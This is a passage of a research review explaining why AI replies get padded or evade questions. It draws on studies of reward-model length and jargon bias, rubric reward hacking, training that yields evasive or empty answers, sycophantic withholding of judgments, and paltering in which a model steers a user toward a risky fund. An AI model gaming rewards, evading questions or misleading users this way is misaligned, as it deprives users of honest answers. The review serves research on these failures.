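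Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the reward models. When only one of two replies used a list, annotators chose that reply 65.5 percent of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. A reward model could have learned both preferences from this data and exaggerated them. This explanation works less well for vagueness, which had about the same correlation with people's choices in the training data as in the constructed pairs, so the data do not seem to have favored it. The researchers suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that annotators penalize vague claims less because they are harder to prove wrong.

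The human sample is small, at 100 pairs per feature, so a result near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points. The vagueness pairs needed specialist knowledge, so three of the paper's authors judged them instead of recruited participants. They agreed with each other more than the participants did on any other feature, but they had designed the study and could presumably tell which version was the vague one. A disagreement rate of more than half is large, and I would not expect outside experts to prefer the vague versions, but repeating the test with such experts would make the figure more reliable.

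### Retraining against vague replies

The paper's remedy is to add new comparisons to the training data. The researchers started with existing pairs in which neither reply had the unwanted feature, such as vagueness. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the reply that annotators had rejected, and kept the other reply as the preferred one. A reward model trained on a thousand such pairs gets many examples in which the vague reply is rejected.

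Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, but two features account for all of the improvement. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
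| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Skew alone can mislead, as the results for length show. The retrained reward models favored longer versions less often, which was closer to people's overall rate, but they agreed with people on individual pairs hardly more than before. They seem to have learned to mark down long replies in general without learning which ones deserved it. The original models did not favor structure or sycophancy more often than people did, so lowering those rates could only move the models further from people's preferences.

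Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. The researchers did not use the corrected scores to train a chat model, so it is still unknown whether that would produce more specific answers.

### When the longer reply deserves its score

People often want detail, and a longer answer can be better because it contains more of what they need, as Singhal and colleagues concede. If the assistant in the reserve example had spent a paragraph on whether the bank could really sell its gold, a reward model should have scored the answer higher for it.

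Attempts to remove the effect of length on the score support the point. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer replies did not win more often than shorter ones, the correlation with length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 percent to 52.6 percent, barely above chance. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a similar result for two other methods, which each weakened the link between length and score but more than doubled the failure rate on questions where annotators favored the longer reply. A developer who eliminates the correlation will therefore probably get a reward model that undervalues necessary explanation.

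A correlation between length and score isn't evidence of bias by itself. The constructed pairs are better evidence, because reward models favored the longer version 60.1 percent of the time and people only 33.7 percent. These pairs are imperfect. The instruction was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, but the longer version in the paper's own example adds real information, that exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day. That should have helped the longer version with human readers, but they still mostly preferred the shorter one, so people's taste for detail can't explain why reward models favored the longer version more often than people did.

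The objection is even weaker for vagueness. The vague and specific versions are about equally long, and the specific one has more detail about the aspect that matters most, so someone who wants detail should choose it.

### Checkable answers and long mistakes

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer. Outputs still tend to grow during this kind of training, but the growth is mostly in the reasoning, which the model writes before its answer and chat products usually hide or collapse. A model can reason for thousands of tokens and then give the user a single number, so these results are only indirectly relevant to visible padding.

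When DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, wrote more and more during training, many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that part of the growth could come from a detail in the training formula. The method, called GRPO, has the model write several outputs for each question. An output that scores above the group's average gets a positive advantage A, and one that scores below it gets a negative advantage. Training then makes each token in the output more or less likely by an amount proportional to

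A / L

where L is the length of that output in tokens. Take two wrong outputs, each with an advantage of −1. If the first has 100 tokens, the push against each token is 0.01. If the second has 1,000 tokens, the push is 0.001. Both are equally wrong, but training discourages each token of the long one only a tenth as strongly. For correct outputs the division works the other way and favors short ones. The expected result is a model that is brief when right and long-winded when wrong.

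Liu and colleagues replaced the divisor L with a constant and compared the two versions on a small Qwen model learning competition mathematics. With the original formula, outputs kept getting longer after reward gains had slowed. With the corrected formula, wrong answers were substantially shorter and reasoning performance did not fall. Outputs still lengthened somewhat as reward rose, so some of the extra reasoning was probably useful. They also found division by L in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older method whose formula doesn't include it, which suggests that it was a programming convention nobody had thought much about.

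Other work broadly supports this. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect outputs produced longer responses than training on correct ones alone. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong outputs ran longer than correct ones when a small Qwen model was trained with the division. It is less clear how much the division matters. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), its effect in a single GRPO step is small, because the pushes toward correct outputs and away from wrong ones roughly balance. In a later variant, GSPO, correct outputs have more influence and the division makes outputs shorter.

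*Cliff* (2026) argues that GRPO lengthens outputs only when correct ones are already longer than wrong ones, so a model cannot gain by length alone. The apparent contradiction with Liu and colleagues seems to arise because the two analyses start from different formulas. The result in *Cliff* follows if every token carries the full advantage A. With the division by L that Liu and colleagues criticize, each output's total push would be the same whatever its length, and the result would differ.

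Checking answers does not in itself reward length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also attributes the reward for length to choices about averaging, and notes that Liu and colleagues' correction makes training updates noisier.

### Checklists that reward mentioning everything

Most questions people ask a chat assistant have no answer that a program can check. For these, some developers now use a checklist, also called a rubric. A judge model marks each item as met or not met, and the reward is usually the weighted share of items met. In principle this should work well against padding, since each item could be a piece of information that a complete answer must contain. Whether it does depends largely on what the items require and how the score combines them.

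*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) sorted 12,956 checklist items by type. Items that reward a reply for including something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while items that require the judge to verify correctness or that forbid something carried 8.6 percent. This imbalance is understandable, because it is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could go off topic.

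When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no separate reasoning stage, was trained on medical questions with such checklists, its average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three leading models, which did not see the checklists, then used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate replies from before and after training.

| Quality | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
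| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

When judges had the checklists, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions, but without them they preferred the original on 78.4 percent. The items that improved most were among the easiest to satisfy, such as safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer. The share of these disclaimers that replies included rose from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, while the share of specific facts rose only from 21.1 to 33.7 percent.

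Two things weaken the case against checklists here. The researchers told the judges to rate a short accurate reply above a long one with several errors, so the overall ratings partly reflect the researchers' view of padding. The evidence is also correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues point out, because length and checklist scores rose together but nobody changed the checklists to see whether the replies would change.

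*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. It first edited 300 medical answers from an untrained model and measured how the edits changed the checklist score. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase could change it.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on this score with its reasoning mode switched off, so any growth was in the visible reply. Replies became about four times as long. Checklist coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but a second score, based on physician-written criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One such criterion is whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly. In one reply, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the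 trained model produced about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

Making replies shorter hardly helped. A stricter limit during training cut their length by 42 percent, but the physicians' score rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. As with the padded reserve reply, cutting text could not supply an answer that was missing or hard to find. Combining the items differently helped more. The score rose to 34.9 when the researchers kept the items' wording but grouped related ones and gave credit only if a reply met every item in a group. It reached 36.7 when the judge gave one grade for the whole list.

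Both figures are far below the untrained model's 54.1, although that model got its score with cautious replies that missed most checklist items. The paper's own version, which also rewrote the groups, scored about the same as the single grade, and its replies were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Adding up the items separately therefore explains part of the drop, but even the better schemes still rewarded extra material. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out random items at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to settle on one template that satisfies them all.

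The harm also depends on the subject. Appropriateness scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing tasks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers no firm explanation for the improvement in writing, but suggests that those models may work extra material into the text instead of adding it separately. On a test of questions about research literature, the ordinary checklist reward slightly outperformed the paper's alternative. Those questions ask for a broad survey, so a reply that mentions more is often a better answer.

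## Why an answer can avoid the question

Rewards for length and breadth help explain why models add text, but are less useful for explaining why they sometimes leave out the answer. The model may have no confident answer, or its training may have made an empty reply safer than a wrong one. Some models also state a judgment about a stranger but omit it when it would apply to the user.

### Uncertain models and wordy replies

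People who are unsure of an answer often hesitate, repeat the question or hedge. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, looked for something similar in 14 language models and called it verbosity compensation. They used five sets of questions with very short correct answers, such as a name or a number. In four sets, the model had to find the answer in a long text, such as a research paper or film script, and the fifth consisted of exam questions. They instructed the models to answer in a single phrase if possible and not to repeat the question or explain.

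An earlier version of *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2025) counted any reply of more than three tokens as wordy, because every correct answer had at most three words. This count cannot distinguish a vague reply from a correct one with an added detail. The published version instead used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check for redundant words, given the question, the reply and the correct answer. Its judgments matched human labels on 93 of 100 replies.

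On average, about a third of the replies were wordy. Llama 3 70B had the lowest rate, at 13.6 percent. The 50.4 percent rate that the papers highlight for GPT-4 is GPT-4o's result on questions about books and film scripts, and the model's average over all five collections was 29.4 percent. These figures need some caution because the main frequencies are identical to two decimal places in the two versions. That is hard to explain if the detector changed, so the published frequencies probably still come from the token count. Mistral 7B's reported average of 74.19 percent also doesn't match its results on the five collections, which average only about 48 percent.

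Zhang and colleagues sorted wordy replies that were at least partly wrong into five types. The last column below separates wrong answers from missing ones.

| Type | Question | Correct answer | Reply | Does it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | It is very large | No |
| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | Pistacia has more species | Yes, wrongly |
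| Enumeration | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit | Partly, with three candidates |
| Extra detail | Which NFL player holds the record for the 40-yard dash? | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds | Yes, wrongly |
| Extra formatting | What types of activities occur? | Alleged phenomena | "Disappearances folklore", in quotation marks | Yes, wrongly |

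Only ambiguous replies clearly avoid the question, so the rate of one third does not measure avoidance. The mix of reply types also varied a great deal. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, repetition made up 68 percent of the annotated replies to exam questions, while enumeration was the most common type for research papers, at 48 percent.

Wordy replies were usually less accurate than brief ones, as measured by recall, the share of the correct answer's words that a reply contains. On questions about research papers, brief replies averaged 57.8 percent and wordy ones 44.3. Across all five collections, the gap was 8.6 points. Wordy replies scored higher in a few cases, including Gemini 1.0 Pro's replies about books and scripts, where they led by 10 points. Longer replies have more chances to include the right words, so recall probably understates the gap. The extra words rarely contained the answer. When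 the researchers cut Llama 3 8B's wordy replies about research papers to their first four tokens, recall fell only from 44.9 to 43.1.

To measure uncertainty in open models, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

where n is the number of tokens in the reply and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. If every token had a probability of 0.98, perplexity would be 1.02. At 0.48 it would be 2.08. For closed models, they sampled several replies to the same question and measured how much these differed. Uncertainty rose with reply length in all four models they plotted, with a sharp increase at around three tokens.

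A model's first token may affect whether it answers directly. When asked for the number of people in a survey, Llama 3 8B gave a probability of 98 percent to "34", the start of the correct answer, 34,432. When asked for the average length of some sentences, it gave 48 percent to "Average", 29 percent to a quotation mark and 18 percent to "15", the start of the correct answer, 15.5. It replied, incorrectly, "Average sentence length: 16.5 words". A reply can stop after a number, but one that starts with "Average" needs more words. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper illustrates it with only six examples.

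None of this shows that uncertainty causes the extra words. An open-ended question might produce both, because it is harder to answer and its answer can be phrased in more ways. Perplexity can't separate uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about how to word it, since both raise it. A better test would keep the question fixed and change the information available to the model, such as by removing the passage that contains the answer. Even if uncertainty does cause the extra words, most types of wordy response still give some kind of answer, so the study is better evidence about padding than about avoidance.

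### When an empty reply is safer than a wrong one

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 if every claim in its reply is correct and 0 otherwise. If each claim independently has a 90 percent chance of being correct, a reply with n claims earns 0.9ⁿ on average. That is 0.23 for 14 claims, 0.59 for five, and 1 for a reply that makes no claims.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward much like this to reduce factual errors in two small models. On questions about a supplied document, one of them, MiMo-7B, cut its claims per reply from 14.2 to 5.4, while the share of replies without an error rose from 35 to 79 percent. Some of the lost claims may have been padding, but Wang and colleagues also describe a common failure in which models avoided errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. Their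 accuracy score would not show this, because a refusal with no claims counts as correct.

The researchers had tried to prevent empty replies with a penalty of up to 0.2 for thin content. A judge model applied the full penalty to a reply that "sufficiently answers the question with no extra details" and no penalty to a rich and comprehensive one. A correct answer with no extra details would therefore earn 0.8 and a longer correct answer 1, so the penalty rewarded padding. In another attempt, they rewarded replies for containing as many claims as the original model's. The replies grew longer, but this method had the lowest accuracy of those they compared.

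The same kind of incentive can also produce a long reply that misses the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward based on

F / (T + 1)

where F is the number of correct claims and T is the total number. In an early experiment, someone asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and went on to give a large number of correct facts about immigration law.

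Under this formula, avoiding the question can score higher than answering it. A reply with 40 claims about immigration law, all true, would score 40/41, or 0.98. A biography with six correct claims out of ten would score 6/11, or 0.55. A reply with a single correct claim about who Wildes was would score only 0.5, because the formula adds 1 to the denominator.

Chen and colleagues then compared several rewards. The detail reward grew with the number of correct claims. The relevance reward was a bonus for replies that a judge model preferred to a reference model's. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's.

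| Reward | Share of claims correct | Correct claims per reply | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding accuracy and detail produced the replies with the highest accuracy and the most correct claims in the table, but GPT-4o judged them least helpful. The researchers inspected the replies and found more statements that were true but general and less relevant to the question. The relevance bonus removed most of this problem but lowered accuracy by a few points. GPT-4o was judging overall helpfulness and no people checked its verdicts, so the last column doesn't measure how many replies failed to answer.

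Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had to penalize evasive answers directly in *Hallucination Self-Play*. They wanted to train a detector for claims that a source document does not support. To produce difficult examples, they trained a second model, the generator, to write wrong answers that the detector would often miss. At first, the generator earned the reward by writing correct answers, which the detector rightly did not flag. The researchers therefore required each reply either to lack the correct answer or to name something absent from the documents.

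The generator then began producing trivial replies and refusals. These passed the new check because they lacked the correct answer, and they contained no false claim for the detector to find. Yang and colleagues responded by scoring any such reply −1, below the 0 given for an ordinary failure.

They define an evasive answer as one that does not directly give the key information the question asks for and instead offers a vague description, a restatement or partial information. In their example, the question asks for the death date of the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy. Naming William Crookes and calling him a prominent chemist of the mid-19th century is evasive, but saying that he died in 1905 is not, even though the year is wrong.

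Without the penalty, 277 of 500 replies earned a positive reward, compared with 91 with it. Some of the 186 extra replies were presumably evasive, but the paper doesn't count them. In a check of ten replies from each version, seven were genuinely false without the penalty and nine with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The generator's task was also unusual because its prompt told it to write false answers. The comparison with an ordinary assistant holds only in that a grader looking for false statements has nothing to mark down in a reply that makes almost no claims.

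### Replies that take no position

Users sometimes ask for a judgment they may not want to hear. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe personal conflicts and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions. Seven models responded to each post twice, first when it was presented as the work of an unnamed third party and then when it was presented as a message from the user. GPT-4.1 labeled the position each reply took, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

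One writer boasted that while on jury duty they recognized the defendant as a college acquaintance they disliked, kept quiet about it and pushed the jury to convict. When a model was given this as someone else's story, its reply called the conduct highly unethical. When the story was presented as the user's own, the reply was milder but still mentioned that jurors should be impartial. When a note added that the user had been feeling sad, the reply described a sense of satisfaction as understandable.

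When a model had judged a post's author to be in the wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left that judgment out of 28 percent of its replies to the user, and Llama 3.3 70B left it out of 46 percent. Changes in the other direction were rare. On the opinion posts, GPT-5 took no position on 17.6 percent of the opinions it had previously disagreed with and 23.5 percent of those it had partly accepted.

Li and colleagues read the replies that took no position and found four patterns, though they give no counts:

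- Selective engagement, which appeared in all the models, picks out the least contested part of a post. A user who accused political groups of hypocrisy, citing hostile comments online, was told that online discussions can become heated.
- Rephrasing restates the opinion and adds a remark such as "it's a complex issue". Gemini 2.5 Flash did this most.
- Display of concern turns to the user's presumed feelings, and was most consistent in DeepSeek-V3.
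- Topic-shifting questions, seen in GPT-5, invite the user to say more without addressing the opinion.

Part of the difference between the two versions may come from the prompts rather than from avoidance. The third-party prompt included a request for comment on the post. The user version contained only the post, and someone who states an opinion is not necessarily asking for a verdict on it.

The effect of mood is better evidence because both versions contain the user's own post and differ only in a note about the user's mood. When the note said that the user was angry, GPT-4o's rate of moving from disagreement to no position rose by 63 percentage points, though the exact figure is uncertain because it had initially disagreed with only about 40 posts. Gemini also showed large increases under nearly every mood, while Claude's replies to the opinion posts changed little. Sympathy alone does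 not answer a distressed user who asks whether they acted wrongly, though a gentler tone may be right.

### True statements that mislead

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech made without regard for its truth. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models and looked for four forms of it. Empty rhetoric is fluent, persuasive text without substance, which makes it a kind of padding. Paltering means using true statements to mislead, as when a salesperson mentions a fund's strong past returns but not its high risk. The other two are weasel words, such as "many experts say", and claims without evidence.

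An answer can mislead the user while avoiding the question. In one scenario, GPT-4o-mini had instructions to promote an investment fund and information that the fund was risky and opaque. The user said, "I'm assuming the risks aren't really a concern, right?" The risks were a concern. The model replied that every investment carries some risk, that high returns often come with more risk, and that the fund suited investors comfortable with this, without saying whether the user's assumption was wrong.

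Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after preference training for users' immediate satisfaction. They tested the models mainly in a simulated shop, where the assistant had information about the products' features and the customer could see only the prices. The table shows how much more often each form appeared after training, apparently in percentage points.

| Form | Shopping | Advice and sales | Political questions |
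|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Paltering | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Weasel words | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Unverified claims | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

The trained models and the shopping scenarios came from the same earlier project, which may be why the increases were so much larger there. User satisfaction also rose, and more than 80 percent of replies received the top rating.

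The researchers then estimated how much each form harmed customers' decisions. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 on their scale before training and 0.89 after. Empty rhetoric had no clear effect in either case, so for these customers, at least, a selective account of a product did much more harm than flowery language.

The labels came from another model, o3-mini, which matched the majority of human raters 70 to 90 percent of the time. The raters hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trained models are also small and old. The study is good evidence that training for immediate satisfaction can have this effect, but weak evidence about how common it is in current assistants.

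### Do models avoid questions on purpose?

Liang and colleagues argue that an AI system can have an "effective intent", which depends on the outcomes it prioritizes, and an "effective belief", which depends on how it represents reality internally. They contrast this with Bergstrom and Ogbunu's view that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense and that its bullshit is defined by its designers' intent.

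Their main evidence compares what a model appears to believe with what it tells the user. They put a statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and take the probability of the answer "true" as its belief, p. Its claim to the user, y, is 1 if it presents the statement as true and 0 if it presents it as false. They then calculate

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y over many statements. An index near 0 means that claims closely follow beliefs or systematically reverse them, as a consistent liar's would. An index near 1 means that claims and beliefs are almost unrelated.

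Preference training raised the index by 0.285 in the shopping scenarios. When the prompt included information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had it 11.8 percent of the time before training and 67.9 percent afterward. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for the false claims.

But a model that had learned to say yes to nearly every customer would also have a high index, even without any plan to mislead. The index measures indifference to the truth, as the researchers intended, and it requires a claim that can be true or false. A reply that describes picture quality but omits whether the television has the requested screen makes no such claim about the screen, so the index can't show why the information is missing.

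The other experiments have similar limits. The mood notes show that a model can take a position in one context and omit it in another, but a learned association between sad users and comforting words would be enough to produce this. The generator also could have produced empty replies without any purpose. If a few happened to score well, training would have made such replies more common.

To get better evidence that a model avoids a question on purpose, researchers could first show that it can answer, for example by asking the same question in a separate conversation with nothing at stake. They would then change only the consequences of answering. A model that withholds the answer when giving it would defeat some goal, and gives it otherwise, is behaving as if it had a reason, especially if it does the same in situations unlike its training. None of these studies looked for an internal step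 that represents both the answer and the reason for withholding it. Finding one, and showing that altering it changes the reply, would be the most direct evidence.

The text of a single reply isn't enough to determine why a model avoided the question. A model might describe Crookes as a chemist of the mid-19th century because it lacks the year of his death, because its training penalized a wrong year more than a missing one, or because it lost track of the second half of the question. A model that planned to conceal the year could write the same sentence.

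The studies support the narrower conclusion that training and context can make a model omit or misstate information it has. Calling this "effective intent" adds little if the term means only that the behavior earned rewards, because correct answers earn rewards too.

### Refusals and clarifying questions

An open refusal also leaves the user without the information, but the user knows this and can look elsewhere. The reply about Leon Wildes usefully admitted that details of his work were missing, but then buried the admission under facts about immigration law.

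Training can reward a model for admitting it doesn't know without rewarding vague answers. For questions with short answers, Wang and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for saying "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Vague answers also earned 0 because they did not match the correct one. A model therefore scores best by refusing only when its chance of being right is below 10 percent. On a set of trivia questions, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 65.9 to 28.9 percent and its correct answers rose from 33.7 to 45.4 percent. Yang and colleagues scored both refusals and evasive answers −1. That made sense for a model meant to generate false answers, but it would penalize an ordinary assistant for admitting it doesn't know.

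A model's ability to refuse can depend on an instruction in the prompt. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" in half of the training prompts. When they left it out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt.

A clarifying question is useful if the user's answer could change the reply. In the reserve example, "Has the bank pledged any of its gold?" is useful because the verdict depends on the gold. The answer to "What interests you about central banks?" wouldn't change the reply, and the question resembles the topic-shifting ones that GPT-5 put to people who had shared an opinion. The assistant can also give the direct answer with its caveat about the gold, and then ask whether the gold is free to sell.

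## Why readers take padded answers for thorough ones

The clearest evidence that people can miss an unanswered question comes from research on spoken answers. Rogers and Norton ran four experiments with a mock political debate in which one speaker always gave the same answer, about universal health care. In the first, 333 people watched the debate on video. Some heard a question about health care before this answer, and others heard a question about illegal drug use. Afterward, they picked which of four topics the question had been about.

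Of the viewers who heard the health care question, 85 percent chose correctly. Of those who heard the drugs question, 45 percent did, and another 40 percent thought it had been about health care.

Rogers and Norton suggest that the dodge impaired people's memory of the question. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that many viewers never retained the question and inferred it from the answer, which would mislead them only when the speaker dodged. In that case, the 45 percent who remembered the question after a dodge and the 40 percent who guessed it from the answer should add up to the 85 percent who named it correctly after a direct answer, and they do. In the other three experiments, the sum is within about seven points of the direct-answer figure. Under either explanation the dodge works, because people who infer the question from the answer can't notice that the two don't match.

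Of the people who saw the dodge, 39 percent could name the question actually asked when they had no special instruction, compared with 69 percent when they had been told to watch for whether the speakers answered. Among those told to consider how much they liked the speakers, 25 percent could name it, which was not reliably different from the result with no instruction. Rogers and Norton take this as a sign that listeners judge the speaker by default and do not check the answer.

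The second experiment added a question about the War on Terror, which is much further from health care. Seventy percent of listeners remembered this question, compared with 54 percent for the drugs question. Listeners also rated the speaker lower, at 2.75 on a six-point scale of trust, liking, honesty and ability. He got 3.28 after the drugs question, about the same as the 3.46 he got for a direct answer. Among listeners who heard the drugs question, those who remembered it rated him no lower than those who had forgotten it, so remembering a question evidently doesn't mean noticing, or minding, that he didn't answer it.

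Fluency mattered too. In the third experiment, the speaker either dodged the question smoothly or answered it directly with many pauses and "um"s. Participants rated the smooth dodge 3.24 and the halting answer 2.78. Language models almost never hesitate this way, so their readers do not get that cue.

In the last experiment, the researchers kept the text of the question on the screen while the speaker answered, which raised recall of the question after a dodge from 39 to 88 percent. The size of the basic effect is uncertain, though, because recall for the same video, with no caption and no instruction to look for dodges, was 39 percent in two experiments and 67 percent in another.

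### When the question stays on the screen

Before the first experiment, Rogers and Norton had 48 other people read the health care answer and choose the question it fitted best, and 94 percent chose the one about health care. The answer's subject was clear in writing, but this did not test whether readers notice a dodge, because nobody had told them what the speaker had been asked.

Chat users are more likely than the debate audience to notice when an answer avoids the question. They wrote the question themselves, and it usually stays on the page above the reply, much like the caption that raised recall to 88 percent. Almost anyone who asked a chatbot about drugs would notice if it answered about health care.

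The reserve reply is harder to catch because it does not change the subject. If the user took the multiple-choice test from the debate experiments, they would correctly say that the question concerned reserves, and the test would count the dodge as detected even if the user had missed it. The user has to compare the reply with the exact question to notice that it lacks a yes or a no. Similarly, Rogers and Norton say that a television caption as vague as "the economy" might help a speaker dodge, because almost anything the speaker says will seem to match it.

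Chat users also have a reason to care about the answer, which should make them more careful than someone watching a stranger's debate. Rogers and Norton expected motivation to affect how many dodges people caught, but they found no difference between people who had voted in the 2008 presidential election and people who hadn't. Voting was their only measure of motivation, and a rough one.

### Length as a sign of strength

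Readers who do not check a reply closely have to judge its quality some other way. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished between systematic processing, in which people work through a persuasive message's arguments and assess them, and heuristic processing, in which they save effort by applying a simple rule, such as that experts are usually right. Chaiken expected people to process a message systematically when the judgment had consequences for them.

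To test this, Chaiken had students read an interview with a university administrator who gave either two or six arguments for an unpopular proposal, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. Six arguments were more persuasive than two to students who expected to discuss the same topic later, and the administrator's likability made no difference. For students who expected to discuss something else, likability mattered and the number of arguments did not. The experiment supports the distinction between the two kinds of processing, but the less involved students did not use quantity as a shortcut.

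Petty and Cacioppo found such a shortcut in 1984, when they gave students either three or nine arguments for a campus policy. Catapano's *15 reasons you should read this article!* (2023) describes a study of this design. Students with little at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students with more at stake found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three, but nine weak ones less persuasive. Uninvolved readers in Chaiken's experiment may have responded differently because the likable or unlikable administrator gave them an easier cue to use.

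Neither experiment quite tests padding, because nine arguments contain more information than three. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, came closer by keeping the arguments the same and changing the number of words. They proposed that people learn from experience that "length implies strength", since good arguments often come with more detail. In their experiment, 120 students read an interview with a graduate student who was not much in favor of protecting the environment. The long arguments averaged about 160 words, and the short ones gave essentially the same information in about half that.

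One or two weeks earlier, the students had listed everything they could recall about the topic, including things they had done themselves. On a 15-point scale, the long version changed opinions by about 1.5 points more than the short one among students who had listed the least, and by about 0.1 points more among those who had listed the most. The difference in the least informed group was statistically significant, but the test of whether length affected the three knowledge groups differently was not, and each group had only about 40 people. It is therefore plausible that knowledge makes readers less swayed by length, but this experiment does not establish it well.

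The students also rated the speaker as slightly more expert when the arguments were long, but they did not rate the arguments as more valid. A padded chat reply would probably have a similar effect, seeming more knowledgeable without making a better case.

In a more recent experiment by Catapano and two colleagues, 369 people saw a social media post that gave either three or nine reasons to try a brand of cold-brew coffee. Giving nine reasons made the writer seem more expert but also more biased. These two impressions largely cancelled out, and people who saw nine reasons were no more interested in trying the coffee than those who saw three. The researchers got similar results in two experiments with restaurant reviews. Readers may be less likely to suspect bias when an assistant explains central bank reserves, because it has no obvious reason to promote them, but they could become suspicious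 if it were recommending a product.

Chat users often have a lot at stake, which should encourage them to read carefully. But they often know little about the subject, which is why they asked, and this limits what careful reading can achieve. The reserve question is unusual because the padded reply gives the size of the reserves and the user knows the monthly cost of imports. Anyone who reads closely can divide the first by the second to find how many months of imports the reserves would cover.

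### Irrelevant facts can weaken a judgment

Research on the dilution effect seems to point the other way. People who predict a student's grades from how many hours the student studies may make a less extreme prediction if they also learn the student's hair color, as if the useless fact had watered down the useful one. According to *The Moral Dilution Effect*, which extends the idea to judgments of people's character, researchers have also seen the effect in product evaluations and probability estimates.

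On this account, adding the history of special drawing rights to "Yes, for 7.5 months" could make the reader less confident in the answer. But the effect is not dependable. *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (Highhouse, Freier and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered study in which 796 people predicted students' grade averages, with or without irrelevant information. The study did not find the effect.

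The effect of an irrelevant detail may depend on what the detail is. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart argue that such details change how well a person seems to fit a category. A detail untypical of hard-working students weakens the prediction of high grades, while a typical one can strengthen it. If the same holds for chat replies, a remark about the gold standard might make a reply about reserves seem better, because it is the kind of thing an expert would mention. Nobody appears to have tested this.

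Dilution and the length cue may also share a cause. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes dilution partly to the same assumption of relevance that Grice described. Extra facts may sometimes blur a clear answer and sometimes seem to support it. When a reply contains no answer, as in the reserve example, there is nothing clear to blur.

### Longer explanations raise confidence

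Experiments with language models variously measure whether readers like a reply, believe its answer, or come away knowing the right answer. These outcomes are easy to confuse. Readers could like the padded reserve reply even if none of them learned the right answer from it.

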